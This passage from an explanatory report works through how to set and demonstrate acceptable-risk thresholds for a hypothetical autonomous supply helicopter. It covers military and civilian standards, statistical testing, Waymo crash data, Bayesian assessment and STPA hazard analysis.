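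The index specifies how much work is required and does not measure risk. However, if a programme skips the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager must then decide whether to fund the analysis or ask for a High risk to be accepted. This default is sensible because it stops a team from reporting a low risk only because it has not done the analysis.

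An optional appendix suggests judging any defect that remains after the work is done by the number of independent barriers between it and the accident. A defect that can lead directly to a death is a High risk. With one working barrier left, the risk is Serious, with two it is Medium, and with three it is Low. For the helicopter, the argument about the thermal sensor would then depend on whether the sensor fails independently of the main camera. If dust blinds both at once, the aircraft has no second barrier in the conditions where it most needs one.

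### What changes when the software has learned

Level of rigour rests on the assumption that people who examine the requirements, design and code carefully enough will find the mistakes. An inspector who read every line of the landing-site model's code would mostly find instructions for multiplying and adding numbers. The model distinguishes a soldier from a sandbag using millions of numerical weights, which are learned in training and which nobody can read as rules. The requirements are no easier to examine, because nobody can write down what a person looks like from above in every posture, uniform and light.

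Civilian standards have the same difficulty. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes how several industries assign a level according to the danger, then prescribe development rules whose strictness depends on that level. It concludes that machine learning should not come under the rules for "classical" software. In aviation, software levels run from A, for failures with catastrophic effects, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a learned component can meet the limited set of requirements for level D, the second lowest. A function that might land an aircraft on a person would normally belong near level A.

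Rigour can be redirected towards the things that do shape a learned model, such as its training data. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) presents fourteen level-of-rigour tasks for AI across five stages of a Navy programme. Such tasks can reveal that a training set has no winter images, but they give no assurance that a model trained on good data will recognise a particular soldier in the snow.

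But learned models bring back a measurable error rate, which the military standard had given up on. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that developers build these models knowing they will sometimes fail, and testers can measure how often they do on images the model has never seen. NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation command, therefore states in a set of slides that expectations for an AI function have to include a likelihood of success, though those for traditional code do not.

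A numerical threshold makes more sense for a learned model than for a conventional program, and prescribing an amount of code inspection makes less sense. Like any failure probability, a measured failure rate holds for only one operational profile and one version of the model. The measurement can also be wrong. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office, counts a system as assured only if its risks are tolerable, including the risks in how those risks are understood. A programme could reasonably require both a measured failure rate below the threshold and enough rigour in the data and testing to make the measurement believable.

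### The helicopter's threshold

Suppose the army sets its threshold at fewer than one person struck per million landings. At 10,000 landings a year, the fleet would take a century to complete a million. If the aircraft struck people at exactly the threshold rate, the chance of an accident in the first year would be about 1%. An accident that year would therefore be unlikely, but it would not prove that the aircraft had exceeded the threshold. Ten years without an accident would also be only weak evidence that the aircraft met it.

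The threshold is easier to use after splitting it into two factors, how often a person is on the site and how often the aircraft then fails to avoid that person. If somebody is on the site in one landing per thousand, then

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

and the system may fail to avoid at most one such person in a thousand. Testers can work with this second factor, because they can put a dummy on the site for every trial instead of waiting for a soldier to wander onto one landing in a thousand. In the replayed approaches described earlier, the aircraft failed to abort for 2 dummies in 100 on its moderate setting. That is 20 times the permitted rate. On the most cautious setting it missed none in 100, which is encouraging but, as the next section calculates, far too few trials to establish one in a thousand.

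The first factor depends on soldiers, not the model. If discipline slips and people are on the site in one landing per hundred, the system must miss no more than one in 10,000. The two factors can also affect each other, because soldiers who have watched the aircraft turn away from people a dozen times may stop keeping clear. The army could order everyone to stay off the site, but the Department of Defense advises against relying on procedures and training alone when an accident could kill someone. The Department of the Air Force puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and limits the credit it gives to safeguards that depend on people.

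An average miss rate can also hide a high risk to one group. Suppose 5% of the people on landing sites are lying down, wounded or asleep, and the model misses one in 50 of them and nobody else. The overall miss rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a thousand, which is right at the limit, but the rate for people lying down is 20 times the limit. The army would do better to set a limit for each group it can identify, and to decide whether one failure that strikes six stretcher-bearers counts once or six times. The threshold as worded counts people, so that failure counts six times.

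### How other fields decide what is acceptable

One in a million is the army's own choice, and other fields would have reached their answers in other ways.

| Rule | A risk is acceptable if | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | each catastrophic failure condition has a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less | The aviation regulator |
| British "as low as reasonably practicable" | reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth | The operator, then a regulator or court |
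| Positive risk balance in automated driving | the vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers | The licensing authority |
| EU AI Act | what remains after safeguards is "judged to be acceptable" | The provider, under official supervision |
| AI developers' capability thresholds | safeguards match what the model is able to do | The developer |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure in the aviation rule from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems, which gives one in ten million, then divided by a hundred because they assumed that a large airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If one of the helicopter's deliveries takes an hour, the army's threshold is a thousand times looser. The comparison is a little unfair, since an airliner may carry hundreds of people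 and the helicopter carries none, but it shows how far the army is from the strictest practice. For software, aviation prescribes levels of rigour, much as the military standard does, and does not require anyone to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion.

In the middle of the range, the British rule has no fixed stopping point, so a team that has met its threshold must still consider what else it could reasonably do. Suppose the helicopter just meets its threshold, so that the fleet can expect 0.2 deaths in 20 years of service, and thermal cameras would halve that. If the army values preventing a death at $10 million, the cameras are worth $1 million. Fitting them to all 20 aircraft at $100,000 each would cost $2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject them, but the British rule would probably require them, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.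 The American standard has a weaker version of the same duty, to reduce each risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made a positive risk balance, meaning less harm than human drivers cause, a condition for licensing automated vehicles. The rule is appealing because it ties approval to whether people are better off. But if crewed helicopters struck five people per million landings, an uncrewed one that struck four would pass, even if most of the four were wounded soldiers whom any pilot would have seen. The result also depends heavily on the baseline, since a tired pilot at night is easier to beat than a rested one at noon.

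The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to judge that the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk are both acceptable, but it sets no numerical threshold. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not apply to the helicopter. Providers it does cover will have to find a threshold elsewhere, perhaps in one of the other rows.

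Unlike the other thresholds, capability thresholds do not measure risk. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if, among other things, it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then put sufficient safeguards in place before release, and for a Critical capability, during development as well. Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies. None of the three policies limits how many people a model may harm per year or per million uses.

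An AI developer's capability levels most closely resemble the level of rigour in the military standard. Both apply where nobody has a credible probability, and both base the required precautions on how bad the harm could be and what the software could do. They differ in who controls them. A government department wrote the military standard's severity categories, and a contractor cannot accept the remaining risk on the government's behalf. An AI developer writes its own capability levels, tests its model against them and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

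### Who gets to set the threshold

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the policy research group AI Now Institute, object to this arrangement. They start from a distinction made by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal analysis of risk. Starr separated the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of how much risk a society will tolerate. He thought that in a democracy, technologists should answer only the first. He did recommend figures for nuclear power, an upper bound of one death per 10,000 people a year and a design target of one per 100 million, but he meant them as proposals for others to decide on.

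Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no comparable public decision exists for AI, and that developers have filled the gap with their own thresholds, which they justify by citing a race with China and speculative catastrophes. They criticise developers' early 2025 policies for promising that models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining or quantifying the term. They also say that developers have reversed the role of the *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In established practice, the threshold is set first and the safety case shows that the system meets it, whereas Google DeepMind's framework derived a target from the safety case. Officials who recognise the vocabulary may then approve a system that has never met a defence standard. Because military and civilian standards are partly based on each other, weakening military standards could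 also weaken those for power stations and hospitals.

For contrast, they offer *safety integrity levels*, which industrial engineers use to state how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. Level 1 allows failure in up to 10% of cases, and level 4 in no more than 0.01%. The helicopter's protective function is needed when a person is on the landing site, so its threshold of one failure in a thousand is at the least strict end of level 3. A claim in this form can be proved wrong, unlike a promise to avoid catastrophe.

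Their history is less convincing as a description of the military's own rules. Under the American standard, acceptable risk is whatever an official is willing to accept. A programme can get approval for its own version of the matrix, and at the Air Force's test complex a squadron commander can accept the risk. Few voters have deliberated over these rules. The standard also assesses software without a failure probability, so omitting one is not in itself a break with defence practice. The process includes a user representative for the soldiers at the outpost, but not necessarily anyone to represent the villagers next to it.

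The objection to letting the seller decide still stands. A programme manager may be under pressure to field the helicopter, but he does not own shares in the company that built it, and he needs someone more senior to sign off on the worst risks. The argument about context is also strong. A general-purpose model has no mission, and without one it has no exposure or failure probability. If a contractor built a language model into the helicopter, the army could not estimate how many soldiers the aircraft would hit from the developer's assessment of how much the model could help a novice make a virus. The paper contains no evidence that systems approved under self-set thresholds have failed more often than others. Its argument is about who should hold the authority and how precisely they should have to state their claims, and I think it holds on both points regardless of the failure record.

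### When waiting also costs lives

A strict threshold leads to deaths if it holds back a system that would have saved lives. Suppose that until the helicopter enters service, trucks make 10,000 deliveries a year to the outposts along the mined road, and two soldiers die each year doing so. On its moderate setting, the helicopter misses 2 people in 100. If somebody is on the site in one landing per thousand, it would strike 20 people per million landings, or 0.2 a year. That rate is 20 times what the army's threshold allows, but each year spent improving the helicopter would lead to about 1.8 more deaths than using it as it is.

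The US department's leadership makes a much broader version of this argument. In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what people intend. Kapusta and colleagues, writing from the department's AI office a year earlier, also wanted faster fielding, but they expected to save time mainly through clear and consistent requirements. A contractor who knows on the first day what evidence the army will demand can start collecting it then, which saves time without requiring extra risk.

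Khlaaf and Myers West would not accept the comparison with truck drivers. They exclude human performance as a benchmark for defence AI because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways, and because safety concerns the harm a system does while pursuing its purpose, however valuable that purpose is. The first is a good reason to check who gets hurt as well as how many. The second goes too far in a case like this, because a soldier's death from a mine matters as much as a death from a helicopter. An army that leaves deaths from mines out of the calculation has made a choice about soldiers' lives without admitting it.

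The helicopter's figures are fairly robust to sampling error. Two misses in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 7 in 100, but even that rate would mean 0.7 deaths a year, compared with two on the road. The assumption that the flights replace the trucks is weaker. If the trucks keep running because the helicopter cannot lift fuel drums, the road deaths continue and the helicopter deaths add to them. The calculation also leaves out every hazard that was absent from the replayed approaches.

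Hegseth's general judgement is not enough to answer such questions for a particular system, because the benefit of speed varies between systems. Speed may save two lives a year on one aircraft but only make the maintenance schedule more orderly on another. Without an estimate of what is lost through delay, the argument would justify accepting any risk.

The existing rules already allow for cases where the estimate is good. The army could accept 20 people struck per million landings at outposts on the mined road for one year, and keep the limit of one per million everywhere else. Even counted per landing, a fatal risk of that size is Serious, so a program executive officer would have to sign for it and the users' representative would have to agree. The end date matters because the most likely outcome at 0.2 deaths a year is a year without an accident, after which there will be pressure to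 treat the temporary figure as the new threshold.

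## How much testing a threshold demands

A year without an accident would prove little about the helicopter fleet, so the army needs to know how long an accident-free record must be to count as good evidence. A short calculation gives the required length, which for strict thresholds is far longer than any test programme.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability *p* of ending in failure, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run would take extraordinary luck, so testers can reject large values of *p*. By convention they reject any value that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject is the solution of

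(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the failure probability at 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 such trials.

The army's threshold is one person struck per million landings. Establishing that the aircraft meets it would take about 3 million landings without a strike, or 300 years of flying by the whole fleet. The test plan includes 100 flights with dummies. Even if the aircraft avoids the dummy in all 100, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3%, 30 times the permitted one in a thousand. The same limit applies to the most cautious setting in the replayed approaches, which missed no dummies in 100.

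The 95% describes how the rule performs over many uses. An aircraft exactly at the limit will pass one time in twenty. The chance that an aircraft that has passed is within the limit also depends on how good the aircraft was likely to be before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Good systems can also fail under this rule. A helicopter that misses one person in 3,000 has a third of the miss rate the army allows, but it would have only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a miss. A team can allow for some bad luck by planning a longer test, of about 4,700 trials with one permitted miss or 6,300 with two. It has to choose the plan before it starts, because adding trials after every miss until the results meet the requirement would give a bad aircraft several chances to pass.

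### Staging the rare event

If every trial has a dummy on the site, the team needs only about 3,000 trials without a miss to show that the aircraft misses no more than one person in a thousand.

The saving depends entirely on the other factor in the threshold, the assumption that somebody is on the site in only one landing per thousand. Suppose the true figure is one in 200. With the same miss rate, the risk is

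1/200 × 1/1,000 = 5/1,000,000,

and the aircraft misses the threshold by a factor of five. Nothing in the 3,000 trials would reveal this, since the team decided where the dummies went.

So the army has to measure how often people are on the site, perhaps with cameras at outposts that crewed helicopters already supply. If the cameras record someone there in 10 of 10,000 landings, the best estimate is one in a thousand, but the 95% upper limit is about 1.7 in a thousand. Multiplying the two upper limits gives 1.7 per million, still over the threshold. Each limit also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the army's confidence that both are right could be as low as 90%.

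Dummies also have to be as hard to detect as people, in the same mix of postures, clothing and light. If the army sets a separate limit for each group, as it probably should for people lying down, each group needs its own 3,000 trials. The four kinds of dummy in the test plan (standing, lying, half hidden and moving) would then need 12,000 trials in total.

### Trials that repeat each other

The team has 300 flights, so it would have to run most of those trials in simulation. Suppose it builds 30 scenes, each with its own terrain, lighting and dummy, runs each scene 100 times with small changes in wind and approach angle, and finds no failures. These 3,000 runs are not 3,000 independent trials, because a model that recognises a dummy on one patch of gravel will probably recognise it again when the wind is two knots stronger.

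A rule of thumb from survey statistics converts such runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per scene and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same scene. For a rare failure, a correlation of 0.1 means that if one run in a scene fails, any other run in that scene has about a one in ten chance of failing too. With *r* at 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as 3,000/10.9, or about 275.

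| How the team divides 3,000 clean runs | Effective trials | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 scenes, 100 runs each | 275 | 1.1% |
| 300 scenes, 10 runs each | 1,580 | 0.19% |
| 3,000 scenes, 1 run each | 3,000 | 0.1% |

New scenes therefore add much more evidence than repeats. If the team ran each scene 100 times, it would need about 327 scenes and 32,700 runs to match 3,000 independent trials. Scenes take people time to build and repeats take almost no effort, so a simulation report that gives only the number of runs should make the reader suspicious.

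The weak point is *r*, because the answer is sensitive to it and a team that has seen no failures cannot directly measure how failures cluster. At a correlation of 0.5, the 30 scenes count as only about 59 trials and the limit rises to 5%. The rule is also only approximate for a run with no failures, because it comes from calculating the error of an average. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, build the dependence into the statistical model instead. They add a second unknown, the probability that the next execution fails when the last one did, and the assessor must state a level of confidence that executions depend on each other.

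### Why the strictest thresholds are out of reach

Staging works for the helicopter because engineers can name the dangerous event and arrange it. They cannot stage a flight computer failure caused by a design mistake that nobody knows about. Butler and Finelli of NASA examined this case in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

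Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug because the remaining bugs would be so rare.

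Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure drops to 16 days. A digital flight control system already receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed save no time, and testers also have to check whether each output was correct.

Butler and Finelli also reject a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. Calculating the combined failure rate this way assumes that the versions fail independently, which no experiment can confirm at such low failure rates. The same applies to adding a thermal camera to the helicopter, because two sensors that each miss one person in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 only if they fail independently.

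Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion and explain why progress slows. Testers find and fix the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 1/22 of the total test time so far after the 40th failure, and 1/70 after the 130th. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

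They also consider combining test results with evidence of good engineering practice and models of the system's structure. This raises the reliability an assessor can justify, but not to the level of one failure per billion hours. Still, they don't dismiss that requirement as absurd. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of a single failure, which seems a reasonable requirement for one system among many.

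Testing can still do a good deal despite these arguments. The rule of three requires 30,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate the 0.01% limit of the strictest safety integrity level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the standard that defines those levels, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the strictest level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. But testing becomes infeasible well before the threshold reaches one in a billion. One accident per million one-hour deliveries is only "moderate reliability" on Butler and Finelli's scale, yet the helicopter fleet would need three centuries to demonstrate it without staging.

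### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

Automated driving is the best place to check this reasoning, because automated cars have now driven the required distance. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure calculation to road deaths. The rate for American drivers was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to do this.

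Smaller differences take much longer to establish. A fleet would have to drive roughly 5 billion miles to show that its death rate was 20% below the human rate. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, excluding freeways. The first three rows below follow from its published percentages, and the last applies the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

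| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Is the mileage enough to show a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 crashes | About 180 | Yes |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | About 440 crashes | About 80 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 crashes | About 3 | Yes |
| Death | About 3 deaths | Not reported separately | No |

Three crashes are enough to show a difference here because the expected number is 58, far above even the upper end of a 95% interval around three, which is about nine. For deaths, the expected number is only about three. A fleet with no deaths over this distance would have an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles and would narrowly fail Kalra and Paddock's test. With one or two deaths, it would fail by a wide margin. Waymo also says that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes.

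These results also vary in how thoroughly other researchers have checked them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, who work with Waymo's data. The 2024 comparison covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. The 2025 comparison covered 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. It is the latest peer-reviewed comparison of crash rates that Waymo lists. Waymo itself has applied the same methods to the remaining 215 million miles, using crash reports that outsiders can download and recheck.

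Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were almost as large when Waymo's cars were compared with drivers of the newest cars.

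The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's figures show 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. There were 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, against an expected 13, a difference too small to rule out chance. Some conditions are also largely untested. None of the cities gets much snow, so two hundred million miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles would provide very little evidence about how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter. Quartz (2026) also reports that, according to analysts, the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

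Waymo collected nearly all of the evidence after it had begun carrying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock were right about when it would arrive. Waymo describes the crash comparison as retrospective validation and uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is ready. The army could do something similar by starting with two aircraft instead of 20. If the two made 1,000 landings a year between them, even a rate of 20 people struck per million landings would mean an expected 0.02 people struck in the first year.

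### Adding what engineers already believe

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses the car's driving record but no information about its design. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's view that their conclusion is correct if miles without an accident are the only evidence. According to another message in the same discussion, this assumption is unrealistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions that justify some confidence before it drives at all. It would be more useful to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

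Bayesian inference provides a way to do this. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the simplest prior, which makes every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average failure probability is then one half before any testing and 1 in 3,002 after 3,000 trials without a failure. This prior is very pessimistic for a carefully built machine, but an assessor who picks a more optimistic one must justify its exact shape. The choice would hardly matter if testing produced many failures, because the data would outweigh the prior. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when there are few or no failures, the conclusion is seriously sensitive to assumptions that nobody can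 justify.

*Conservative Bayesian inference*, as used by Zhao, Salako and colleagues in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable assessment of the system after the test.

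For the helicopter, suppose an assessor has examined the training data and the results of similar models. Before the staged trials, she is 80% confident that the aircraft misses no more than one person in 10,000, which is ten times better than the limit. The least favourable prior puts the whole 80% at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 20% just above the limit of one in 1,000. After *n* clean trials, her confidence that the aircraft meets the limit is at least

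0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after about 1,730 trials, instead of the 3,000 that she would need by the rule of three. (The two figures of 95% differ in meaning, since hers is a degree of belief about this particular aircraft.)

| Confidence before the trials that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000 |
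|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The belief has to concern a stricter bound than the limit itself. If the assessor is only 80% confident that the aircraft meets the one-in-a-thousand limit, the least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability exactly at the limit and 20% just above it. An aircraft at either value is almost equally likely to produce a clean record, so her confidence stays at 80% however long the test runs.

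Critics can fairly object that the prior largely determines the result. Raising the starting confidence in the table from 50% to 90% removes three-quarters of the testing without any change to the aircraft, and an assessor who starts at 95% needs no trials at all. A contractor will find it cheaper to argue for a higher starting figure than to fly another thousand approaches. The method does at least state the assessor's belief in one sentence, so a sceptic can ask what supports it. The best support would be a record showing that when assessors were 80% confident in their predictions about earlier systems, about 80% of those systems performed as predicted. An army buying its first aircraft of this kind has no such record, so it would be wise to check whether it would make the same decision with a starting confidence of 50%.

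Even with this method, the strictest thresholds require an impractical amount of testing. To show that a system meets the full threshold of one in a million per landing, an assessor who began 90% confident of one in 10 million would need about 830,000 clean landings, or 83 years of service.

The quality of the record matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car's plan, and that can fail by interrupting needlessly or by letting a dangerous plan continue. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would have to allow for every possible split, and Salako and Muhammad show that seemingly cautious ways of using such a log can still lead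 to dangerously optimistic claims. The helicopter's log should therefore distinguish needless aborts from missed people. After an abort, somebody has to reconstruct the event to establish whether it was needless, because the landing that would have shown this never took place.

### When an update resets the count

Suppose the helicopter passes 2,400 staged trials and then misses a dummy lying in shadow. The contractor adds pictures of shadows to the training data and retrains the model. The 2,400 trials were run on the old version, so the team cannot simply add new trials to that count.

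Littlewood and Strigini explain why even a small repair to ordinary software causes this problem. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much worse it could be than the old one. They see no way to become confident that this hasn't happened except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining is a more drastic change than a typical repair, because it can alter millions of weights at once. The new model may recognise dummies in shadow but fail on some that the old one recognised easily.

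Starting again from zero after every change would throw away useful evidence. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, extend conservative Bayesian inference so that an assessor can count safe operation from before a change if she has grounds to believe that the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a car that stays the same while its surroundings change, for example from winter to summer. The assessor states how confident she is that the probability of failure in each scenario is no higher in the new conditions, and the old evidence then reduces how much new evidence she needs.

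The team cannot assume that a retrained model is no worse than before. It can replay all 2,400 recorded trials through the new version overnight and check for new misses. This is well worth doing, but it gives less assurance than 2,400 new trials would. The contractor may have tuned the model on the same scenes, and a replay cannot show how the aircraft would have flown if the new version had steered it differently.

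Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison. The pooled figures are a good measure of how the service has performed since it began, but a weaker guide to the version on the road today.

If the contractor retrains the helicopter's model every month, each version makes about 830 landings. Even if it completes them all without an accident, the upper limit on that version's accident rate is 3/830, or about one in 280 landings. The army could gather more evidence about a single version by freezing the model for a year, but it would have to accept the faults it already knows about, and the evidence could still go out of date in service even if the software doesn't change. A fault that endangers people might justify an update during the year, but a slightly better choice of landing sites probably would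 not.

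## Identifying the rare events to test

A test team can stage a rare event only after somebody has thought of it. The helicopter's test plan includes dummies, breakaway cords and jammed satellite navigation because analysts had listed people, power lines and jamming as dangers. Analysts can extend the list by reasoning backwards from the harm they want to prevent, or by systematically combining known conditions. Both methods miss some events, which teams tend to discover when the system is in service, sometimes through an accident.

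### Reasoning backwards from a loss

In older methods of hazard analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and then trace the consequences. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that these methods overlook accidents in which every component works as designed. In one of its examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The motion of car ferries in Washington state triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks.

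System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the Department of Defense's manual on test strategies uses as an example, starts from the losses and works back in four steps.

In the first step, analysts ask everyone with a stake in the system what they cannot afford to lose. For the helicopter, that would be lives, the aircraft and the delivery. They then write down the hazards that could lead to each loss. STPA gives "hazard" a narrower meaning than usual, a state of the system that will cause a loss in the worst surroundings and that designers can do something about. A power line is therefore not a hazard in STPA, but "the aircraft comes too close to an obstacle" is. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten. The helicopter might have four:

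- it descends within 10 metres of a person
- it comes too close to an obstacle
- it rests on ground that will not hold it
- it leaves an outpost without supplies

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. An operations desk at the base sends the helicopter out and tells the outpost when to expect it. The flight computer, using the landing-site model, commands the descent and any abort. Cameras, the laser scanner and switches on the landing gear supply its feedback. The diagram can reveal a flaw before any further analysis. In this one, no arrow runs from the soldiers at the outpost to the aircraft, so they can't call off a landing even though they have the best view of the site.

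Third, the analysts consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. The table shows these four ways for the command to abort.

| Type of unsafe command | Helicopter example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The computer does not abort when a person is on the site |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The computer aborts after touchdown, while soldiers are unloading |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer aborts when the aircraft is too low to stop its descent |
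| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The aircraft stops climbing before it has cleared the wires behind the site |

The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about, such as an abort while soldiers are unloading. For example, the helicopter might settle so gently into deep snow that the switches on its landing gear do not register the touchdown, so the computer still treats the aircraft as airborne. When soldiers walk up to unload, the model correctly detects people on the site, and the computer follows its rule and takes off among them. Leveson and Thomas describe an accident that began in a similar way. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, so the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots, who expected the reversers to open, applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft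 forward into a highway embankment.

The army's 300 test landings do not cover this scenario because they use dummies to test the approach, not the unloading. Covering it would take only a few landings in deep snow, with dummies that move in after touchdown.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more, at a much lower cost. They advocate the method, so an outside example is useful. The Department of Defense describes how experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. For example, some handovers between the human and the autonomous controller were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre intended to make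 the handover safe was possibly unsafe itself. The mandatory reviews had therefore left gaps, but the case doesn't show how many issues the STPA team also missed, or how many of the 50 would have caused an accident.

The department also warns that the quality of the results varies widely with the analysts' expertise, and that STPA does not directly produce a probability or severity. Its output needs a separate risk assessment before anyone can place it in a risk matrix.

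Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe command in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are provably complete, but no such proof exists for the circumstances in which a command is unsafe. Analysts have to think of those circumstances, such as snow, themselves. When the system includes a learned model, analysts can readily use STPA to produce the scenario "the model does not detect a person, so the computer does not abort", but it gives them little help in predicting which people the model will miss, and in which light.

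### Six hazards of a language model

Analysts can also apply STPA to software that only produces text. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Their presentation, *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, applies STPA to a language model that searches a collection of documents and bases its answers on what it retrieves. In their fictional case, intelligence analysts question the model about material they have collected, with business intelligence used as a stand-in.

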